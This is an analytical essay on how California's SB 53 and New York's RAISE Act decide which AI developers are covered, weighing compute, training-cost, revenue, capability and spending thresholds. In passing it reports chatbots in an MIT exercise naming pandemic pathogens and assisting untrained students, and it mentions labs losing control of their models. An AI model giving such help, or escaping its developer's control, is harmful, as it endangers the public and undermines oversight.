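The first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). An early count by the United States Studies Centre found three, from developers including OpenAI and xAI. Epoch's mid-2025 list has only two with central estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and in 2026 Epoch still described it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

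Epoch had expected much faster growth. In May 2025 it projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 in its slower scenario to about 80 in its faster one. Epoch assumed that investment in the largest runs would keep rising and that other developers would continue to follow at a distance.

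The true number at the end of 2026 is probably higher than the few models with public estimates, because companies rarely disclose their compute, but it could still be well below 30. Epoch's median scenario extended the historical growth in training compute, while Anthropic's statement shows that a leading developer advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26. Transformer also reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This is another reason to expect fewer very large runs.

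Epoch's count of models would also differ from a count under the Act. Epoch counts only new pretraining runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built on it, count as one model. Under the Act, if a model is above the threshold, so is every later version of it. A company that pretrains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it into four products has five frontier models, while Epoch would count one. Epoch's projection could also miss a model whose pretraining uses fewer than 10^26 operations but whose total exceeds that once reinforcement learning is included.

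### New York's register

New York has opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer there has to identify itself to the state, whereas in California it can decide privately that it is covered and start to comply.

The difference matters most for companies that are close to a threshold or keep their training secret. If Microsoft published no SB 53 framework, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had no frontier model or had overlooked the duty. A registration requirement would resolve that doubt only if the company registered. Registration would also give officials a list of companies to contact. Without it, California's Attorney General would have to compile that list from the kinds of evidence used here.

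New York's revenue threshold is also $500 million, so its register should include most of the companies in California's upper tier. It won't include smaller frontier developers, because they don't have to register.

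## Why did a revenue test replace tests based on training cost?

California dropped the cost test before it added the revenue test. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024, covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, turned SB 53 into a bill on frontier models with no cost test. The revenue test came about a week later. Lawmakers explained why they added the revenue test, but nobody seems to have explained publicly why the cost test was dropped.

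### How SB 1047 priced a model

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to value their computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Developers had to use this rental price even if they owned their chips or had paid a different price, and salaries and data did not count. They calculated the cost themselves, and the bill required only that their assessment be reasonable.

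From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million training-cost threshold, apart from annual increases for inflation. This would have protected developers with small budgets. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, for example, the law still would not have covered any new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

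A model's compute cost would also have set the maximum fine. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed up to 10% of that cost for a first offence and up to 30% for later ones. Developers would therefore have had reason to prefer a low cost estimate, both to avoid being covered and to limit their fines.

### The same model at different prices

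Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 83 million chip-hours. Under SB 1047, the cost of the run would have been 83 million times the average price of a chip-hour.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Covered by SB 1047? | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
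| $2.00 | $167 million | Yes | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.50 | $125 million | Yes | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $83 million | No | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $42 million | No | 2.88 × 10^26 |

On these assumptions, the cost test makes no difference when chip time costs more than about $1.44 an hour, because every model trained with more than 10^26 operations then costs more than $100 million. Below that price, the cost test determines who is covered, and each halving of the price doubles the computing a developer can use without coming under the law. If prices fall, two companies could train identical models a year apart, and the law might cover only the first. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones if their price rises by less than their speed.

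A training-cost threshold loosens as computing gets cheaper, so a developer could stay under it by waiting for prices to fall, even though the resulting model would be just as capable. The loosening has some merit, since it keeps the law aimed at the biggest spenders.

Discounts also make a training-cost test ambiguous. Suppose cloud companies advertise H100s at $2.50 an hour, while large customers who sign year-long contracts pay $1.10. The same training run would cost $208 million at the first price and $92 million at the second. SB 1047 did not specify which counted as the market price. Contract prices are often confidential, so a developer that chose the lower figure would have been hard to contradict.

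The test would also have favoured efficient companies. At $1 per chip-hour, a developer with 20% utilisation would have needed twice as many chip-hours as one with 40%, so its run would have cost $167 million instead of $83 million. The law would have covered only the less efficient developer, although both did the same number of operations.

### The veto and the working group's criteria

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, by the San Francisco Public Press's count. In his veto message he criticised the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", arguing partly that smaller ones might be as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not suggest a revenue test, and his objection to singling out expensive models does not support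 singling out high-earning companies instead.

The governor then appointed a working group to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, 2025.

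The group advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose, and did not recommend a particular number. Lawmakers might exempt companies with few employees or low revenue if they wanted to shield startups, or base the threshold on how models perform in tests of dangerous skills if they wanted to prevent misuse.

The group then gave three practical criteria. "Determination time" is how early a developer can know whether it is above the threshold. "Measurability" is how easily people can work out the quantity and agree on the method. "External verifiability" is whether anyone outside the company can check the result. The group considered external verifiability important because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may conclude that it doesn't. It said this had happened under an earlier AI law in New York.

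The table applies these criteria to the three tests.

| | Training cost | Training compute | Revenue in the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| How early can a developer know? | Before training, from the planned run and current prices | Before training, from the planned run | When the previous year ends |
| How easy is it to measure? | Hard, because it needs chip-hours and an agreed market price | Fairly easy, though developers can dispute which operations count | Easy for most companies, which already keep accounts |
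| Can outsiders check it? | Rarely, because they need both the chip-hours and the prices | Sometimes, if they run or monitor the data centre | Usually for listed companies, less often for private ones |

Training cost is harder to measure and check than compute because it depends on both the size of the run and prices, and both are uncertain. Revenue avoids both uncertainties. A company also calculates its revenue once a year, whereas a cost test would have required it to calculate the training cost of every large model separately.

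The weakness of a revenue test is that a company may not know its tier when it starts training a model. A company that starts a training run in September 2026 and plans to release the model in March 2027 could estimate the training cost on the first day, but it can't be certain of its tier for the release until the end of December, when it knows its sales for 2026. This seems a minor drawback, because most companies can forecast their sales a few months ahead, and only those near the threshold need to worry.

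In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the working group said training compute may be "the most attractive option" for measuring what a model takes to build, because other measures, including monetary cost, are hard to compare across developers. But it thought compute worked best as an easy first filter to find developers that might deserve closer attention.

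The working group was also wary of thresholds based on company size. Business groups later quoted its warning that such thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable", since they could miss small developers of influential models and catch big companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. SB 53's revenue test therefore can't be called the group's recommendation, though it fits one purpose the group mentioned, protecting startups.

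### July 2025: compute alone, then $100 million in revenue

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, mainly about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and creating a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. On July 8, three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener rewrote it to add safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting.

That version defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's bill, as MultiState noted at the time. A startup with no sales would have had the same duties as Google once it started a training run of that size.

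Senator Scott Wiener's July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill as applying only to "a small number of well-resourced companies". The bill at that time let the Attorney General revise the definition of a covered developer, but required that it stay limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier. Wiener was presumably relying on the expense of a 10^26-operation training run to exclude poorer companies, since his statement to the committee described the companies above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But the definition didn't measure a company's resources directly, and a startup could raise enough money for one run without having a large compliance staff.

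The Assembly's privacy committee added a direct measure on July 16. Its amendments, which Wiener accepted, limited the definition of a large developer to companies that also had annual gross revenues above $100 million. The amended text appeared the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The committee's analysis credits the figure to Anthropic, which had mentioned it on July 7 in a proposed transparency framework for AI developers. This doesn't show that Anthropic asked the committee to adopt it.

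The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for the change. The first was to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", which a revenue test does. The second, less convincing reason was the working group's finding that compute alone is an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. The group objected that compute is a poor measure of risk, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model. Revenue might be a rough sign of how many customers a developer has, but the committee did not make that argument, and the group had specifically warned against thresholds based on company size.

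### September 2025: $500 million and two tiers

The next changes came out of negotiations. On August 27, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was talking to the bill's opponents in the tech industry while trying to win over the governor. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments two days later. Lawmakers added those amendments to the text on September 2 and amended the bill again on September 5.

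The September 5 text has both the $500 million threshold and the two tiers, but the threshold probably came slightly earlier. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, corrected on September 5, already reports the increase to $500 million and dates the latest amendments to the previous Friday, August 29. The article says the bill exempted all but the largest companies, so the lower tier had probably not yet appeared. For a few days, the bill may have had a $500 million threshold and no duties for any company below it.

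The lower tier partly made up for the higher threshold. Taken together, the changes affected smaller companies in opposite ways:

- A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have had the full duties under the July 17 text. Under the final text it has only the basic ones.
- A frontier developer with revenue of $50 million would have had no duties in July. It now has the basic ones.

It is harder to establish who asked for each change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not name an opponent. At the committee's hearing on September 11, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing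 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He mentioned the new requirements for small developers as part of that deal, but did not say who had wanted them.

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions had involved the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical help, and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the outlet asked who was involved in particular edits, Wiener's office said it couldn't answer. The outlet's later article, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the committee disclosed no records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

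TechNet is unlikely to have suggested the higher revenue threshold, given its public position. In a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, it objected to using developer size at all and asked for a test based on the model's risk. It could still have privately preferred $500 million to $100 million because more companies would escape the full duties. Anthropic had no obvious interest in the increase, since its revenue was above both figures.

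The committee approved the bill 12–1 on September 11. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on September 13.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Wiener gave the clearest explanation of the revenue test at the September 11 hearing, when Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked about dangerous developers with revenue below $500 million. He replied that startups have fewer resources, so lawmakers did not want to give them the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". He called this a balance and pointed out that the smaller companies would still have some duties. Anthropic also argued, in its letter of support, that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is a weak reason for a revenue test applied after a compute test, because any company that benefits from the revenue test has already trained, or started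 to train, a very large model.

None of these statements compares revenue with training cost, so the reasons for dropping cost are inferences. The best supported one rests on the working group's remark about monetary cost. Wiener had the group's report when he rewrote SB 53, and said he was following its recommendations. The July 8 text also directed the Attorney General to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company could tell whether the law covered it. A test that depended on the average price of cloud computing would have fit those instructions poorly.

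Transformer offers a political explanation, which is that SB 53 addressed one of the main criticisms of SB 1047 by regulating companies instead of models. That is only partly right, because the compute test, which applies to models, still comes before the revenue test.

Another possible reason is that a revenue test is easier to explain to startups. Opponents of SB 1047, including the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, argued that its liability rules would hurt small technology companies, even though the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. A startup's owner can look up its revenue but might not know what its next model will cost to train. This is a guess, and Wiener has not said that it influenced him.

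Whatever the motive, the change replaced a measure of a model's scale with a measure of a company's ability to comply. Training cost reflects scale much as compute does, but it also depends on chip prices. Revenue reflects ability to comply imperfectly, as the example of Safe Superintelligence shows.

Suppose a well-funded startup with no sales spends $278 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at $2 per chip-hour. SB 1047 would have given the startup the full duties, while SB 53 gives it only the basic ones. Now suppose a retailer with $20 billion in sales trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations when chips rent for $1 an hour. The run costs about $76 million, so SB 1047 would not have applied, but under SB 53 the retailer is a large frontier developer.

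SB 1047 did not cover models that cost less than $100 million to train. Under SB 53, however, low revenue only reduces a developer's duties, so the Legislature could set the revenue threshold high without completely exempting any developer.

### New York's move from cost to revenue

New York directly replaced cost tests with a revenue test. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature on June 12, 2025 with tests based on cost. In that version, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

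The bill also covered some much smaller models. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. Training a distilled model with 5 × 10^24 operations would take about 3.5 million chip-hours under the assumptions above. At $2 an hour, the model would cost $6.9 million and count as a frontier model, but at $1 an hour it would cost $3.5 million and would not.

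The clause would have extended coverage to more models than companies. A developer whose only frontier models were students like that $6.9 million one would have needed about 15 of them to reach the $100 million in total spending that made it a large developer. The clause mattered mostly for companies that had already trained an expensive frontier model and then released cheaper versions of it.

In October 2025, Gluck observed that California's revenue threshold could cover a different group of companies from New York's cost threshold. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the final law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's.

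The most likely reason for the change is consistency, since a company can now use one revenue figure to check its status in both California and New York. The change also removed some developers from New York's law. For example, a startup with $200 million in revenue that had spent $300 million on computing to train one frontier model would have been a large developer under the original bill, but is not one under the revenue test.

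## Do the two tests pick out the developers that pose the greatest risk?

SB 53's two tests are uneven at identifying the developers that pose the greatest risk. The compute test probably finds most of the companies able to build the most capable general-purpose models, but by 2026 it was missing many of the leading models they released. Replacing a cost test with a revenue test changes which companies a law covers, but not how dangerous their models are. The revenue test measures ability to comply, and its most serious flaw is that it places lighter requirements on a rich laboratory that sells little.

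*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three views among researchers on compute thresholds. Some support them if lawmakers design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The evidence since 2025 mostly favours using them with other measures.

### Why compute is a sensible place to start

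The practical case for the compute threshold is strong. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and most companies don't need to because they are nowhere near 10^26. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, and outside estimates put only a handful of models above the threshold. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources that big training runs need. They can also predict roughly what a run will produce from "scaling laws", formulas that relate computing to performance, so a government has time to prepare before the model exists.

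AI's abilities have also grown along with compute over the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every five and a half months. Over much the same period, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AI went from barely telling dogs from cats to passing the bar exam.

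That history can't isolate the effect of compute, because training methods, data and other factors also improved in those years. It does suggest that a model trained with a thousand times as much compute as another will almost always be more capable. It is much less useful for comparing models trained with 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which is the kind of distinction SB 53 draws. Even the largest known training run doesn't guarantee a clear lead, as Grok 4 showed.

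Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, defend compute as a first filter in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments to the governor's working group. They accept that compute tracks risk less closely than tests of what a model can do, but argue that those tests are harder to define and carry out. Compute is clearer because most developers are at least ten times above or below any given threshold, so they don't need a precise count.

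### Models below the threshold have caught up

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says efficiency usually doubles every 16 months. Recent models suggest a faster pace. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train in February 2025, and by December 2026 Anthropic had advanced the frontier with models that took fewer than 10^26. If those models were at least as capable as Grok 3, as they presumably were, the computing needed for that level of ability fell by a factor of at least 4.6 in at most 22 months, halving at least every 10 months. This is a rough comparison between two companies, and Grok 3 may have been inefficient for its time.

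The table shows how many operations it would take, at each pace, to reproduce an ability that took 10^26 at the start of 2026.

| Start of | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

At the faster pace, a developer in 2030 could match the 2026 model with less than 4% of the threshold compute, roughly the amount used to train Kimi K2. These figures are extrapolations, and efficiency improves unevenly. But even at the slower pace, the compute needed for such a model would fall well below the threshold within a year.

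Smaller models were already close to the leaders when lawmakers were writing the Act. The working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. Only one of them, Grok 3, has a public central estimate above 10^26. Another, Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B, has 32 billion parameters, so by the standard formula it would need about 520 trillion training tokens to pass the threshold, more than ten times as many as the large model in the earlier example. The list doesn't rank the models, and QwQ-32B may have been well behind the best of them. Still, most of the models listed had no public sign of having passed 10^26.

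Performance on particular skills is better evidence than a place on a list. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. They think it unlikely that the mini models passed 10^26 operations. In May 2026, Cursor's Composer 2.5 matched two leading models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations in all, by the earlier rough estimate.

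These examples mostly concern mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. A small model that matches a large one in these areas may be worse in others. This is only partly reassuring, because programming is also the skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

Distillation makes a model's operation count a worse guide to what the model can do. In the earlier example, training the student model took a fortieth of the operations used to train its teacher, and the Act probably counts only the student's own training. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that how much this matters depends on the duty. Separate paperwork for two similar models adds little, so a law could reasonably require only one set. But a rule meant to prevent a particular danger works only if it covers the student too. SB 53's reports are paperwork, but the public also learns of dangers through them,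 and the student may be the version that most people use.

### Computing at answer time

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses to answer questions have both become more important relative to pretraining. The growth of reinforcement learning is a good objection to a rule that counts only pretraining, but a weaker one to SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning. However, the Act doesn't settle which operations count as reinforcement learning.

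SB 53 does not count the computing a model uses when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons longer or tries many times. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a bolder claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that letting a model reason is like making it 100,000 times more efficient. If that held for every task, a model trained with 10^21 operations could match one trained with 10^26, which is hard to believe.

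Arnold and Bernardo have a good reply to the stronger versions of this argument, which is that when two models use the same amount of computing at answer time, the one with more training usually does better. Training compute still helps to rank models, but a fixed number of training operations no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability, because a company can keep adding computing after release. It can also run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less training. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

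The Hugging Face hack may be a real case of danger below the compute threshold, if Anthropic's Sam McCandlish was right that the threshold had left the hack outside SB 53.

The objection that models trained with less compute can still be dangerous is therefore a valid criticism of the compute test. But the test is still useful for identifying the companies, even if it misses some of their dangerous models, because the companies behind most of these models have the resources to pass 10^26 operations and several probably have.

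### The veto message and small specialised models

Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, though he gave no example. He also wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 includes an example of risk from a system that wasn't a frontier model. In 2022, researchers took an AI system that designed new drugs and changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. These were designs on a computer, and making and using such a substance takes skills and equipment that the system didn't supply.

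SB 53 would almost certainly not cover that system, even with a lower compute threshold. A drug-design model learns from narrow data and does one job, so it isn't a foundation model. Newsom's argument therefore counts against the foundation-model definition as much as against the number 10^26. Bommasani and colleagues also note that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computing. The world's most advanced model for a branch of biology might be far below a threshold that lawmakers chose with chatbots in mind.

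Such models may not be "equally" dangerous. A specialised tool mostly helps people who already know how to use its output. The committee worries that frontier models can gather knowledge from many fields and guide someone without training through a whole process. The two kinds of model therefore increase risk in different ways, and a law that covers only one of them can still be useful.

General-purpose models below the threshold also raise that second worry. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students asked chatbots whether they could help untrained people cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens and given other assistance. The paper on the exercise dates from 2023, almost two years before the first known model above 10^26 operations, so it shows that people were already concerned about misuse of models well below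 the present threshold. It is weak evidence of real danger, since nobody tested whether the students could have acted on the chatbots' help. The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The Legislature conceded part of Newsom's point when it found that further legislation may one day be needed for smaller companies' models and for models behind the frontier. That finding, (n) in the text reproduced by AGORA, is narrower than the veto message because it mentions only foundation models, so it does not cover the drug-design system.

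For models below the threshold, the Act otherwise relies mainly on developers' goodwill. It encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving these models. That was easier to defend when nearly everyone assumed that the most advanced models would also be the largest. Now that models trained with less than 10^26 operations are advancing the frontier, part of what the finding describes as a future possibility seems to be happening already.

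### Will a fixed line catch too many models?

The opposite complaint is that models trained with more than 10^26 operations will soon be common. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. It projects similar growth at 10^26, with more than 200 models above that threshold by 2030.

The largest runs are likely to move far beyond the threshold as well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest of 2025, if current trends continue. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, that would be 5 × 10^29. A model just above SB 53's threshold would then have used about 1/5,000 as much computing as the largest, and "frontier model" would be an odd name for it.

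Ball and Ramakrishnan see two problems with this. Officials with little technical expertise would spread their attention over many unremarkable models, and the law would burden more and more companies that only use AI in their own business. Under SB 53, the burden depends heavily on revenue. A startup with an ordinary model in 2030 would only have to publish a few basic facts about it, while a bank or supermarket chain with the same model would have to write a catastrophic-risk framework, follow it and review it every year.

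This is still a forecast, and the number of models above 10^26 has probably grown more slowly than Epoch projected. Even 200 models would come from fewer than 200 companies, since a few developers would train many of them. In late 2026, the compute test errs mainly by leaving out models it should cover.

Both complaints can be right at once. As Reason Foundation argues, a static threshold can miss a new, efficient model while still flagging an old, inefficient one. Raising or lowering the threshold won't fix this, because the two complaints rest on different ideas of its purpose. If the purpose is to find models that can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the purpose is to track the most advanced models, whatever they can do, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. SB 53 has both purposes. Its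 findings refer to tracking the frontier, but its definition of catastrophic risk describes particular harms, which don't become less harmful when better models appear.

### Does revenue put the heaviest duties in the right place?

Laws often impose fewer duties on small organisations. For example, the federal Fair Labor Standards Act lets businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue avoid some record-keeping, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. They want duties to match the risk and the organisation's resources. Google can easily meet the upper tier's duties, but a company with 30 employees would have to take people off other work to do so.

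Revenue is also somewhat related to risk. Companies with high revenue usually have many customers, and a fault in a widely used system can do widespread harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on, where one successful attack could cause countless other failures. But revenue is a very poor guide to dangers that begin inside a laboratory, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer losing control of its model.

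Suppose a laboratory with $5 billion in funding and no sales trains one of the world's most capable models with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses it for research without releasing it. The Act doesn't require the laboratory to publish anything, or to send the state summaries of the risks from in-house use, which are the only regular reports on those risks. The Assembly committee justified the summaries by saying that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and those might be the only risks this laboratory poses.

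Defenders of the two tiers can reply that the laboratory must still report critical safety incidents, and that it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who warn the authorities. The protection for staff is valuable because it gives people inside the company a safe way to report a danger before it causes harm. The other two rules do less, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already occurred, and a ban on false statements doesn't require the laboratory to disclose anything. The Act's civil penalties also don't apply to the laboratory.

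This objection succeeds, but only against the revenue test. Startups are spared because they have few resources, which isn't true of a company with $5 billion. Leaving such a company out of the upper tier also conflicts with the Act's aim of reserving that tier for "well-resourced" developers. The gap is probably narrow, since few companies can train such a model without selling anything, and those that start selling may pass $500 million quickly. Safe Superintelligence is the obvious candidate to fall into it. But a gap that lets through only one or two companies can matter if one of them has a leading model.

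The working group's broader warning about tests based on company size is a weaker objection to SB 53. The group cited Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as relatively small by measures such as number of employees. All three are in the upper tier, or very probably are, so a revenue test captures them better than a headcount test would have.

At present the compute test also excludes nearly all the big companies from other industries that the group worried about. More of them will meet it as 10^26 operations become cheaper, so the revenue test will wrongly include more of these companies.

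### Testing what models can do

Arnold and Bernardo would keep compute as the first filter and then test models for dangerous capabilities. Such tests track risk more closely than compute does and should stay useful for longer. For example, a law could require every developer above 10^25 operations to run standard tests, and impose the heavier duties only on those whose models scored above a set level. That would cover efficient models without imposing the heavier duties on every company that trained one.

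However, a developer can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, and some of the dangers arise during training. It is also unclear which tests can be trusted. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability is what brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Requiring every developer above a compute threshold to run the tests would reduce that problem, but a company could still test half-heartedly.

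Someone would also have to set the pass mark, and companies currently describe their own danger levels in different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes putting the levels for misuse on a common scale of expected harm. Its method compares the harm that would occur anyway with the harm that AI adds. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would cause $200 million of damage a year without AI and $260 million with a new model available. The model adds $60 million, and a law could set its limit in those terms. The $260 million is hard to estimate. The proposal relies on indicators such as benchmark scores, so the result depends on how well those scores predict real damage.

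SB 53 already makes some use of capability thresholds. Each large frontier developer sets its own in its framework and uses them to decide what to do about a model. Compute and revenue determine which developers need a framework. This is a reasonable approach for a disclosure law, given how unsettled tests of capability are.

### Spending on research, and companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by looking first at the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

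Under a test based on research spending, a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research would have the full duties even if it had no sales, while a retailer that trains one model for $76 million would have none. The test would also avoid the question of whether failed runs, synthetic data or generated answers count as training, because all three count as research spending.

A threshold based on research spending would also have weaknesses. Companies would have to separate research costs from the costs of running their products, and the split would be hard for an outsider to check because both often use the same chips and staff. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, though extending SB 53's affiliate rules from revenue to spending could address that.

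Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They may be right about that, but the companies' spending grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and that spending has since grown about fourfold a year, nearly as fast as the fivefold growth in training compute. Some of the money goes on serving customers, so research spending is lower. Even so, a $1 billion threshold that Anthropic might not have met in 2023 would now be a small fraction of its budget, and if the threshold stayed fixed, it could eventually cover companies well behind the leaders.

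Most of their proposal concerns what the law regulates once a company is covered. Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method poorly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for instance if one is a very capable agent and the other is weaker but has dangerous specialist knowledge.

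SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover internal governance, security and in-house use of its models, but the framework and the transparency reports concern only frontier models. An earlier version also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

Because of that removal, a company can qualify as a large frontier developer through one huge model but publish nothing under the Act about a more capable one that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Extending the reports to a large developer's other foundation models would close this gap without changing either threshold. The law would need some lower limit, or companies would have to report on every minor model they released. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest regular disclosures about new abilities, so that nobody has to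 decide what counts as a new model.

The table compares these approaches in five invented cases. The capability column assumes a law that tests general-purpose models above 10^25 operations.

| Case | SB 53 | Capability test | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales spends $1.5 billion a year and trains a leading model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Basic duties only | Full duties if the test finds a dangerous ability | Full duties |
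| Retailer with $20 billion in sales trains an unremarkable model with 1.1 × 10^26 for $76 million | Full duties | None, if the test finds nothing | None |
| Leading developer that already has a frontier model releases a better one trained with 8 × 10^25 | Company has full duties, but no report on this model | Full duties if the test finds a dangerous ability | Full duties, covering this model if the law regulates the whole company |
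| Small company trains a highly capable general model with 3 × 10^25 | None | Full duties if the test finds a dangerous ability | None |
| Small company builds a specialised chemistry system | None | None, unless the law also tests specialised systems | None |

Spending is a better test than revenue in the first two cases, and regulating the whole company solves the third. Neither helps with a small company's dangerous model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit. If models far behind the frontier also gain dangerous abilities, they think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for the rest.

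### Several measures and a regulator's judgement

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests one way to cover those last cases. A law could set several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks such as biology, and apply when any one of them is met. It could then cover a chemistry system without covering every model of the same size.

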